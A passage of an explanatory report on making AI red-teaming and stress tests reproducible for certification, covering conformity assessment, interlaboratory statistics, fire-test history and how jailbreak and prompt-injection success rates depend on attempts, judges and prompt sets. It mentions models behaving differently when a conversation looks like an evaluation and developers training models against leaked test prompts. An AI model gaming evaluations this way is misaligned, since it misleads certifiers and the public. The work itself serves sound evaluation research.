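# Making AI red-teaming and stress tests reproducible enough for conformity assessment

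## What conformity assessment and red-teaming are

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, service, organisation or person meets stated requirements, so that others can rely on this without checking it themselves. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The term covers laboratory tests, inspections, audits and certificates. In the United States, for example, makers of children's products need tests from an independent laboratory, and makers of radio transmitters need a certificate from an approved private certifier.

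Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail by attacking it as an adversary would. A stress test deliberately puts a system under adverse or unusual conditions, with or without an attacker. AI developers and governments use both to look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. Red-teaming is hard to use in conformity assessment because what a red team finds depends heavily on who is in it, and conformity assessment works only if different competent laboratories reach similar results on the same product.

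### From a requirement to a certificate

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the example of a water pipe. A standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and gives a test method for checking whether a sample does. A laboratory tests samples by this method and reports the data. A reviewer compares the report with the requirement and decides whether the pipe meets it. If it does, someone issues a statement of conformity, and the builder who buys the pipe relies on that statement.

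The laboratory's report is separate from the statement of conformity, and different organisations often produce them. The statement is a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer issues it, and a certificate if an organisation independent of both manufacturer and user does. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit cases where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the law penalises selling one and provides ways to get it off the market.

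Surveillance means repeating some of the checks after certification to confirm that the certified statement still holds. The US communications regulator requires certifiers of radio transmitters to take samples from the supplier or the marketplace, check them again and report every year. Pipes from the same factory line change little between checks, but an AI product can change with each update to its model, instructions or filters. Its certificate therefore has to name the system under test, meaning the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory examined.

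The builder at the end of the chain never sees the test, so the arrangement depends on laboratories being interchangeable. ISO says a main benefit of its laboratory standard is that one country can accept another's test reports without retesting. If a laboratory in Lyon would pass the pipe and one in Osaka would fail it, the builder learns from the certificate mostly which laboratory did the work. Manufacturers who can choose their laboratory then have a reason to go to the lenient one.

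### Standards, laboratories and certifiers

A standard is a written document that interested parties agree by consensus and a recognised body approves, for common and repeated use. It can describe a product, how to test it, or how to run the certification programme. Carnahan and Phelps prefer standards that specify a product's performance over those that specify its design, because a pipe maker who only has to meet a pressure requirement is free to try new materials. However, a performance requirement is only as useful as the test used to check it, whereas an inspector can check directly that a pipe is copper and has a given diameter.

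A certificate also covers only what its standard covers. In the primer's example, a standard for the cord of a coffee pot gives no assurance about the heating element. AI certificates can easily have the same gap. A chatbot that resists attacks in English may not resist them in another language, and Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most red-teaming so far has been in English.

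Laboratories have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). It covers staff, equipment, the choice and validation of test methods, measurement uncertainty, records and reports. To stay impartial, a laboratory must also keep looking for pressures on its judgement, such as its ownership, its finances or a commission on sales, and be able to show how it removes or reduces them.

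Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks. An accreditation body sends assessors, who examine the organisation against the relevant standard. Because accreditation covers only specific tasks, a laboratory's accreditation for leak tests on pipes is not evidence of its skill in testing chatbots. Accreditation also does not supply a test method. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories that use standard methods and those that use their own, so in principle two red-teaming firms could each be accredited for an in-house procedure and still disagree about the same product. The usual safeguard is a proficiency test, in which several laboratories test the same or similar items and an organiser compares their results with criteria set in advance.

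The certification body uses the evidence to decide whether the product meets the requirements, issues the certificate and, in many programmes, carries out the surveillance. Some certifiers assess how a company works instead of its products, for example against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. A well-run company can still sell a chatbot that breaks easily, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns against reading an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that any particular AI system conforms to the law.

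### Requirement, test method and pass mark

In everyday speech, "the standard" covers three things that a laboratory needs separately. A requirement is what the product must do. A test method is a set of steps that yields a result. A pass mark is the value the result must reach, together with a rule for results close to that value. The invented entries below illustrate what each part contributes.

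| | Water pipe | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Withstand household water pressure | Resist common attacks |
| Test method | Seal the sample, raise the pressure to 20 bar in one minute, hold it for an hour, look for leaks | Send 1,000 given attack prompts once each at given settings; two trained readers mark each reply harmful or harmless |
| Pass mark | No leak in any of five samples | At most 10 harmful replies, with a rule for results near 10 |

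Two honest laboratories working from only the top row could run very different tests. Each would have to decide which attacks are common, how many times to try each one, and whether a vague but suggestive reply counts as harmful.

ISO/IEC uses the term "decision rule" for how a laboratory takes measurement uncertainty into account when it states that a product conforms. The rule matters most when results are close to the limit. A chatbot often answers the same prompt differently on different days, so a laboratory that counts 9 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts today might count 12 tomorrow. A lenient rule that accepts any count up to 10 would pass the chatbot on today's result. A stricter rule would fail it if it accepted only 4 or fewer, a threshold that a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would meet by luck only about 3% of the time.

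ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) is guidance for people who draft standards and regulations. Its first principle is that drafters should keep product requirements, methods such as test methods, and rules for the whole programme separate. Another is that results should be comparable.

Many AI documents set requirements without specifying how to check that they are met. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds. This is partly deliberate, because European product laws set only essential requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Companies that follow these standards gain a legal presumption that they comply with the law. The vagueness of Article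 15 would do no harm if the standards were precise.

European standards may not set pass marks for AI systems. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgments, and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses of AI. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) found few detailed links between the Act's requirements and checks that an assessor could carry out, and proposed a set of their own. Where nobody has specified the method or the pass mark, the developer or the assessor has to choose, and two assessors can choose differently without either making a mistake.

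### Red-teaming and stress tests

Majumdar and colleagues trace the name "red team" to the war games of the Prussian army in the early 19th century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. American analysts used the same colours in Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending teams to attack classified computer systems to find their weaknesses, and the practice spread through cybersecurity. It reached AI on a large scale in 2023, when a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON drew wide attention.

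Majumdar and colleagues' working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. They think this definition has become too narrow, and see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system and should also cover the organisation around it. That may well be the better use of a red team, but a laboratory that receives a finished product can only test the product, so the narrower sense is the one that matters for certificates.

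Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes four steps. An organisation sets up a team and its objectives, the team writes attack prompts and enters them into the model, the team analyses the replies, and the organisation acts on the findings. In Ofcom's example, a social media platform wants to add a chatbot that children are likely to use. The platform's red team studies past incidents in which similar chatbots produced pornography, asks civil society groups how children come across such material, and uses what it learns to write its prompts. If the team finds that deliberate misspellings get past the content filter, the platform extends the filter.

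Stress tests can cover unintended changes as well as deliberate attacks. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish robustness against intentional manipulation, where someone crafts an input to mislead the system, from robustness against changes that arise on their own. For example, a program that reads medical scans may encounter a different scanner model, a larger patient or a lower dose of radiation. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a tester must first specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which disturbances it has to survive. A system that is robust in one setting may not be in another, so a laboratory cannot test a claim of robustness until both are specified.

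### Discovery and measurement

People use red-teaming for two conflicting purposes, the first of which is discovery. The platform in Ofcom's illustration wants to learn about the misspelling trick before children do, and an exercise succeeds if it finds a new weakness. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, describes the main aim as covering the whole "harm surface", meaning all the ways a system could do harm. For this purpose, testers should have different expertise. A team that knows teenage slang and a team that knows character encodings will find different weaknesses, while a team that repeats another's attacks will find nothing new.

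The other purpose is measurement. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about weaknesses, but researchers increasingly use it to produce numbers. The usual number is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. People use it to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked. When red-teaming is used for measurement, a difference between two teams' results for the same system is error, like a difference between two thermometers in the same glass of water.

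In conformity assessment, a single successful attack shows that a system can fail in that way, however clever or lucky the finder was, because others can usually retry the attack. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that an absence of identified risks does not mean low risk, because flaws often escape red teams, especially those with little access or few resources. It also notes that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make, and whether the model can use tools. A red team's findings can therefore justify refusing a certificate, but granting one relies on attacks that failed, and a reader can weigh those only by knowing how hard and how well the team tried.

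The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a similar distinction in its report on outside assessments. In replication testing, an assessor reruns the developer's evaluation, sometimes with identical prompts and scoring, to confirm the result. In open-ended assessment, the assessor uses its own methods. Even replication is difficult. It can require a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and even then the answers vary from run to run.

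*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, describes ordinary red-teaming as episodic: a team finds important flaws once, and nobody applies the same pressure to the next version. It proposes turning what red teams learn into tests that evaluators can run repeatedly, comparing the results over time. However, developers can learn tests that are reused.

### The dilemma, and four questions

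Suppose a certifier gives two laboratories the same chatbot to test, the same 100 attack prompts and the same rule for judging replies. Both report 4 successful attacks. The developer then gets hold of the prompts and trains the chatbot to refuse all 100. The next year the laboratories agree again, both reporting 0 successful attacks, but an attacker who rewords prompt 37 still succeeds.

Suppose a certifier gives two laboratories the same chatbot, two weeks, and only the instruction "try hard to break it". One laboratory employs linguists and finds 3 ways to get harmful replies. The other employs former hackers and finds 31. The instruction does not go out of date, since next year's testers will bring next year's attacks. But the gap between 3 and 31 comes entirely from the testers, and the certifier has no good reason to prefer either number.

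Any scheme for testing under attack has to settle somewhere between that list and that instruction. Four questions bring out where.

The fixed part of a test may be the exact prompts, a time budget, a scoring scale, the judge, or a test family. A test family is a group of attacks that work in the same way but differ in detail, from which a laboratory can draw fresh examples.

Testers may choose which attacks to try, in what order, and when to give up. Their skill affects the results through these choices, which also cause most of the disagreement between laboratories.

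Unless someone is responsible for updating the test, attackers and developers soon get ahead of it. But if its owner changes it every few months, buyers will struggle to compare this year's certificate with last year's.

An organiser can check whether laboratories agree by sending the same item to several of them and comparing their results. Without this check, a certifier is only assuming that another laboratory would have reached the same result.

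## How agreement between laboratories is measured

Laboratories check their agreement by testing the same thing and comparing results in an interlaboratory trial, which many trades call a round robin. The international standard for running one is ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), usually called ISO 5725. Practice E691, from the US standards body ASTM (2021), covers much of the same ground.

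ISO separates trueness from precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true or accepted value, and precision is how close the results are to each other. Five laboratories whose thermometers all read two degrees too high have good precision but poor trueness. There is no accepted value for how easily a given chatbot can be made to fail, so in red-teaming usually only precision can be checked.

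### The interlaboratory trial

An organiser starts with a written test method and a few materials that span the range the method has to cover. They recruit laboratories, prepare samples as nearly identical as possible, and send the same set to each. Each laboratory then tests every material several times within a short period, using the same method, operator and equipment on identical items. ASTM calls these repeatability conditions. A statistician tabulates the results and reports to a panel, which decides how to handle outliers.

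A trial can include a large share of the laboratories that perform a test. EGOLF, the European association of fire laboratories, ran one on a fire-resistance test that no more than about 50 laboratories performed, according to its *Round Robin Summarised report* (2010). Of these, 32 took part, and nearly all of them tested two identical specimens.

### Splitting the spread in two

The analysis treats each result as a sum of three parts: the average that all laboratories would reach together, an offset peculiar to the laboratory, and a random error that changes from run to run. The repeatability standard deviation, s_r, is the typical size of the random error. The between-laboratory standard deviation, s_L, is the typical size of the offset. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, combines them:

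s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

In the invented trial below, five laboratories attack the same chatbot. Its true attack success rate is 20%, and each run consists of 500 independent attempts.

| Laboratory | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean | Variance of the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 15% | 14% | 2 |
| B | 26% | 30% | 28% | 8 |
| C | 18% | 20% | 19% | 2 |
| D | 17% | 19% | 18% | 2 |
| E | 20% | 22% | 21% | 2 |

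The last column averages 3.2, and the square root of that average gives an s_r of about 1.8 percentage points. The five means have a variance of 26.5, which includes some run-to-run variation. A mean of two runs carries half of the 3.2, so subtracting 1.6 leaves 24.9, whose square root gives an s_L of about 5 points. The square root of 3.2 + 24.9 gives an s_R of about 5.3 points.

Chance alone produces the 1.8 points. For a true rate of 20% and 500 attempts, the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A laboratory that repeats its own test sees only this scatter and cannot tell that its results are 6 points below those of the other laboratories.

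ISO and ASTM multiply these figures by about 2.8 to get limits a certifier can use. About 95% of the time, two results from one laboratory should differ by no more than the repeatability limit, and two results from different laboratories should differ by no more than the reproducibility limit. The 2.8 is 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95%, times √2, because a difference between two results contains the error of both. In the example, the limits are about 5 points and 15 points, so one laboratory could report 13% and another 27% for the same chatbot without either having done anything unusual.

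Making more attempts barely reduces the disagreement between laboratories. With 50,000 attempts per run, s_r falls to about 0.2 points, but s_R falls only to 5.0 and the reproducibility limit only to 14. The remaining offset comes from each laboratory's choice of attacks, its settings and how its judge classifies borderline replies, and repeating the same choices does not average it away. A laboratory that measured 26% this way could report a margin of plus or minus 0.4 points, and another laboratory could still report 15%.

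Physical tests can show the same pattern. The National Bureau of Standards' *Round Robin Flame Spread Tests by the Radiant Panel Test Method* compared results from eight American laboratories on four kinds of acoustic tile. The scatter within each laboratory was similar, but results differed considerably and systematically between laboratories, with the other seven generally getting lower figures than the Bureau. The radiation-measuring instruments and techniques of five of the seven were then checked, which is the right thing to do when each laboratory's results are consistent but the laboratories disagree.

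A small trial also estimates s_L only roughly, however many attempts each laboratory makes. If five laboratories show a spread of 5 points, the true spread could plausibly be from 3 to 15 points. With twenty laboratories, that range would narrow to roughly 4 to 7 points. Few places could currently supply twenty competent AI red teams for one exercise.

### What this does to a pass mark

Suppose the certifier in the example fails any chatbot whose measured attack success rate is above 25%. The chatbot's true rate is 20%, so it should pass. With an s_R of 5.3 points, about 17% of laboratories would fail it, and two laboratories picked at random would reach opposite verdicts about 29% of the time. If the laboratories had no offsets, only about 1 in 400 would fail it. Raising the number of attempts from 500 to 50,000 would reduce the share of laboratories that fail it from 17% to 16%. Halving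 the between-laboratory spread to 2.5 points, still with 500 attempts, would reduce that share to 5%.

Laboratories can also pass a chatbot that should fail, and a developer can exploit this. A chatbot with a true rate of 30% would pass at about 18% of laboratories. A developer who quietly commissioned five laboratories would have about a 62% chance of getting at least one pass to show the certifier.

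A stricter decision rule protects the public but disadvantages developers. To limit the chance of passing a chatbot whose true rate is 25% to one in twenty, the certifier would have to require a measured rate of about 16% or lower. Fewer than a quarter of laboratories would then pass the chatbot whose true rate is 20%. The solution is to reduce s_L by settling more of the method in advance.

### Outlying laboratories

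The statistician first checks for outliers, for which ISO describes two numerical tests. Cochran's test detects a laboratory whose own runs vary too much, by dividing the largest variance in the table by the sum of all the variances. For laboratory B, this is 8 out of 16, or 0.5, which is below the usual threshold of about 0.84 for five laboratories with two runs each. Grubbs' test detects a laboratory whose mean is too far from the rest. B's mean is about 1.6 standard deviations from the overall mean, just below the threshold of about 1.7. ASTM uses two statistics, k and h, for the same purposes.

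So B stays in, but only just. Without B, the reproducibility limit would drop from 15 points to about 9, and the method would look much better than it is. Careful organisers therefore try to explain an odd result before they remove it. EGOLF's *Round Robin Summary report* (2020), on a trial of fire doors, allowed every necessary and possible correction to the data to keep as many correct results as it could.

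Red-teaming calls for further caution because a laboratory that breaks a chatbot far more often than its peers may simply be better at it, whereas one that reports far more leaking from a pipe has probably mounted the pipe badly. The stronger laboratory's attacks may also be the ones that matter to the public. An organiser should therefore have someone rerun B's successful attacks before deciding anything, because if they work elsewhere, the outlier is the most informative result in the trial.

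### Proficiency tests

An interlaboratory trial of this kind examines the method, while a proficiency test uses much the same exercise to examine the laboratories. According to *Guidance on how to conduct round robin tests*, from the British standards body BSI, one round robin can be used to determine a method's precision, to improve it and to qualify laboratories. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run proficiency tests.

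The organiser assigns the test item a value, based on a reference measurement or the consensus of the participants, and chooses how much deviation to tolerate. Each laboratory's score is its result's distance from the assigned value divided by that tolerance. By common convention, a score up to 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one above 3 calls for action.

The tolerance largely determines which laboratories pass. With an assigned value of 20% and a tolerance of 2.5 points, laboratory B scores 3.2 and has to investigate, while laboratory A scores −2.4 and gets a warning. If the organiser instead uses the trial's own s_R of 5.3 points as the tolerance, B scores 1.5, A scores −1.1 and every laboratory passes. A scheme that sets its tolerance from the participants' own scatter will pass nearly all of them, however much they disagree. The tolerance has to be based on how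 the result will be used, for instance on how far a result can shift before the pass mark becomes meaningless.

When one laboratory fails a round, it looks for its own mistake, and its accreditation may depend on finding it. When many fail, the fault is more likely in the method, so the organiser checks the written procedure for steps that laboratories carried out differently. This has happened more publicly in fire testing than in most fields.

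### How fire laboratories found out that they disagreed

In the 1960s European countries each had their own standard tests for how readily building materials burn. In 1968 the American fire scientist Howard Emmons published a comparison in which laboratories in six countries ranked the same 24 materials by their national tests. Matt Bonner, a fire researcher who has gone back to the paper, says in Fire Science Show's *Façade flammability across scales and standards with Guillermo Rein and Matt Bonner* that the rankings agreed no better than random noise. Emmons concluded that in calling one material more combustible than another "we really don't know what we are talking about". *Foreign Technology Concerning Fire Safety Aspects of Polymeric Materials* (Orphanides, 1973) reprinted part of the table, which ranks the materials from 1 (most combustible) to 24 (least). Phenolic foam, an insulating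 plastic, ranked 1 in one country and 23.5 in another.

Professional laboratories ran these established tests on identical samples. But "combustible" had no agreed meaning, so each country had built a test for its own idea of it. Orphanides describes a British test that tracked how far flame travelled along a strip facing a hot panel, and a Dutch one that measured how much heat it took to ignite a second specimen opposite a burning one. A material can do well on one and badly on the other. Emmons was not measuring reproducibility in ISO's sense, which requires a common method. His comparison is closer to telling six red teams to "try hard to break it" and letting each choose its own method.

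The disagreement persisted in a later comparison of 13 wall and ceiling materials, which Quintiere describes in *Fire Tests and Hazard Evaluation*. Researchers classed the materials by the national tests of England, Germany, France, Holland and Sweden, and also by burning them in a full-size room. Over a third of the results were inconsistent. Plasterboard did well and low-density materials did badly, as most people would guess. The conflicts arose over products whose behaviour was harder to predict, for which buyers most need a test.

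By then European governments wanted a single market in building products, but national tests made that impossible. *The Single Burning Item (SBI) test method* (van Mierlo and Sette, 2005) describes how a group of seven laboratories, later nine, began designing a common test in 1993. In the test, a laboratory builds a corner 1.5 metres high out of the product and lights a gas burner at its foot to simulate a burning waste-paper basket. Instruments in the exhaust duct measure the heat and smoke for 20 minutes. The designers specified the calibration and calculations in enough detail for a programmer with little knowledge of fire to write the software.

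The first round robin started in May 1997 with 20 laboratories and 30 products, each tested three times. Only 15 laboratories finished within the tight schedule. The European committee in charge accepted the method on condition that its designers improve it, and they spent another year doing so. They kept soot off the lenses of the smoke meter and evened out the air flow in the duct. They also used software to synchronize the instruments' readings, to remove human interpretation, and added checks that voided any test in which an instrument drifted too far.

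The second round robin, reported in 2005, was partly meant to check whether these changes had worked. The smoke measurements improved somewhat, but the organisers could not show a general improvement on 1997. The repeatability standard deviation was 11% to 20% of the mean, depending on the quantity, and the reproducibility standard deviation was 21% to 34%, leaving out very low values. Multiplied by 2.8, the reproducibility figures mean that two laboratories could differ by 60% to 95% of the mean on the same product. One of the quantities, an index of how fast the fire grows, must be no more than 120 for a product to reach class B. Even with a reproducibility standard deviation of 21%, a product that averages 100 would exceed this limit in about one test in six, about as often as the invented chatbot fails at its pass mark.

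Europe has nevertheless used the test in its building regulations. The test's history suggests that even a very detailed written procedure can produce only limited agreement. Van Mierlo and Sette attribute part of the remaining spread to how laboratories mount the specimen, and part to operators, many of whom took much longer than expected to complete the calibrations. Laboratories also interpreted what they saw, such as burning droplets, very differently, a problem similar to judging a chatbot's reply. EGOLF responded by listing the ambiguous passages in the standard and agreeing on common readings of them.

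Some groups had calculated the uncertainty of fire tests by adding up the known errors of the instruments. A review of all the major round robins suggested that the real uncertainty was much greater. The margin of error that a red team computes from its number of attempts likewise leaves out differences between laboratories.

Newer work compares how laboratories interpret a test procedure before they carry it out. *European harmonization of assessment of fire safety performance of facades*, from BAM, Germany's federal materials-testing institute, describes a theoretical comparison, made before the large burning trials began, of how laboratories understood the draft of a common European façade test. A similar exercise for AI tests would cost very little. An organiser could give ten laboratories the draft procedure and the same set of chatbot replies, and see where they disagree before any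 red-teaming begins.

However, settling on one method can leave some failures undetected. Bonner and Guillermo Rein, with a Polish laboratory, built the same five façades to five different standards and burned all 25. Judged by eye, the results agreed fairly well, and the façade with both combustible cladding and combustible insulation was clearly the worst. But in one small rig, the only one that held the façade clear of the ground and the burner, melted polystyrene dripped, formed a burning pool and set fire to the corner above. The other four rigs could not have produced that failure, so a country that adopted any one of them would have had consistent results and never seen it.

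### Where the assumptions fail for AI

ISO's method assumes that every laboratory receives the same material. This is hard to ensure in fire testing, because each test destroys the sample and the next one comes from another part of the batch. It should be easier with software, since a model can be copied exactly, but many AI products run only on the developer's servers, where they can be updated during a trial. If laboratory A tests in March and laboratory B in June, their results may differ because the product changed, and the formula will count that difference as variation between laboratories.

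An organiser can guard against this by having one laboratory repeat a fixed set of attacks at the start and end of the trial. With 500 attempts, only a shift of more than 5 points would be detectable, while with 5,000 a shift of 1.6 points would be. The extra attempts help here because both results share the same laboratory's offset, which cancels.

The test can also affect the item being tested. A developer who sees the first laboratory's attacks in the logs may block them before the second laboratory begins, and some models may behave differently when a conversation looks like an evaluation. Having all laboratories test a frozen copy in the same weeks would largely prevent developers from blocking attacks between tests. But a frozen copy lacks the live monitoring and quick fixes that protect the product in use, so the certificate would describe a somewhat different system from the one people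 use.

The testers also change between runs. Repeatability conditions call for independent results, but a human red team that has spent a week breaking a chatbot brings what it learned to its second run. Using a fresh team for the second run solves this, but measures something wider than s_r. In analytical chemistry, the *Validation protocol of analytical methods* from the OIV, the international wine organisation, distinguishes ISO's repeatability from the wider total within-laboratory standard deviation, which also includes variation between days and preferably between calibrations. The equivalent for red-teaming would include variation between staff and between weeks, and would better describe how consistent one laboratory is.

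Precision can also change with the level of the result, and ISO has a procedure for working out how. With 500 attempts, chance alone gives an s_r of about 2.2 percentage points for a chatbot that fails half the time and 0.4 for one that fails 1% of the time. How s_L changes with the success rate isn't known in advance. Near zero, results also stop following the bell curve on which the 2.8 depends, because a success rate can't be negative. A trial on a weak chatbot therefore gives little guidance on how well laboratories would agree about a strong one, which is the kind developers will submit for certification.

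Laboratories that use the same tool share its errors. If all five in the example used the same model as judge, and it missed a third of the harmful replies, their results would be closer together and s_L would shrink. But all five would report about 13% for a chatbot whose true rate is 20%.

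## Why attack success rates from different teams rarely compare

In the invented trial of five laboratories, most of the disagreement came from choices each laboratory made before sending any attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft looked for such choices in published research. In a January 2026 paper, they ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates as evidence that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. They conclude that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. Most of their examples are jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

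### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to the results of medical trials. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years on a new drug, doctors care about the figure because it estimates how other patients would do. An attack success rate likewise estimates a probability that holds beyond the attacks in the test. That probability has no definite value until someone specifies four things.

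The threat model describes the attacker, including their access, skill, time and money. The distribution of goals lists the harmful things the attacker might want and how often each comes up. The success criteria define which replies count as harmful. The combining rule turns several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. For example, a goal might count as achieved if any attempt works, or only if the first one does.

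Two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate matching quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first condition, however many patients each trial enrolled. The second condition can fail even when the quantities match, because a laboratory has to use a list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals and a judge in place of the ideal success criteria, and either can be a poor substitute.

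### The best of 392 tries

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, against 31% for an established method called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that the two rates were calculated differently. For the new method, Huang's team collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. A scoring program selected the most harmful-looking reply, and the judge evaluated only that one. For GCG, the team collected one reply per request.

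Suppose a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply on each try. The chance that all 392 tries fail is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so the request counts as a success 98% of the time. Even a 0.1% chance per try becomes 32% over 392 tries, slightly more than GCG's reported rate. The two methods' success rates therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries.

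They then reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of the chat model, sampling 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each setting. On the 13B model, the share of replies that succeeded stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply as the settings became more random. The extra randomness had lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others. As a simplified example, two requests with success chances of 40% and 0% average 20% on a single try, as do two requests with 20% each. Over 49 tries, the first pair scores about 50% and the second about 100%.

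The same effect can make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 tries per request, against a baseline of asking once with no attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries on one of the models, with its sampling set to be very random, the baseline's success rate reached 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage came from the extra tries.

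### Attempts and current models

Newer models are harder to break, but the number of attempts still changes the result. One common test uses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that late-2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for fifteen attempts of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The rate for GPT 5.6 Sol with a single attempt is 3.1%, so a buyer who compared that figure with Opus 5's fifteen-attempt rate would think the models similar.

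A laboratory can't convert a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate with the simple arithmetic above. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance per try, Opus 4.5 would have given way 99% of the time within a hundred attempts, not 63%. Some goals are much harder than others, and the easy ones fall early. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by giving each goal its own chance of success and fitting a curve to how those chances are spread. If R(n) is the success rate with n attempts per goal, their formula for a larger number N is

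1 − R(N) ≈ (1 − R(n)) × (n / N)^c

where c depends on the spread. From 100 attempts per goal, the formula predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, against 12 for a naive estimate. For Opus 4.5, the share of goals still unbroken fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at a hundred, a factor of 0.56. Another tenfold increase would leave about 21% unbroken, so the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be about 79%. That assumes the attacker does not learn from failures and the developer does not intervene.

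Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the method that did worse with one attempt per goal did better with fifteen. A laboratory that stops at one attempt and another that stops at fifteen could therefore disagree about which attack a developer most needs to defend against.

Reporting both kinds of rate removes some of the confusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In areas such as cyber misuse and influence operations, an automated attacker's attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did. The same model would therefore have looked strong or weak depending on which rate was published alone.

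The unit of counting can also be ambiguous within a single document. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Evaluators sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 prompts (1.2%). If one harmful reply was enough to flag a prompt, the share of harmful replies could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the card does not give enough detail to work out the exact figure. For human red teams, Kaur considers it a larger mistake to count an expert's hundred messages as a hundred trials, because when each message is shaped by the answer to the last, the whole exchange is one trial.

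### Requests that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues built their test from 160 requests, each meant to break one of 16 rules in AI companies' usage policies. When simply asked, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall and 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly acceptable. Several only ask whether the model *can* do something, so a model could fail the test by answering yes. Chu and colleagues had reported that political requests succeeded against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more often than any other kind, but that finding is close to meaningless because, by that judgment, complying with most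 of them would not clearly break the policy.

Comparing categories is also a problem because nobody has checked that the requests in each are equally difficult. A model may appear weaker on hate speech than on crime only because the crime requests were more blatant and so easier to refuse. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) raises the same concern about comparing products. A bank's chatbot needs attacks that concern banking, so its attack success rate can't sensibly be compared with a general assistant's.

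A long list of prompts may also provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts would. Prompt writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If 520 prompts come in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

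### Correcting for the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If a is the true rate of successful attacks, the rate that a laboratory should expect to report is

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

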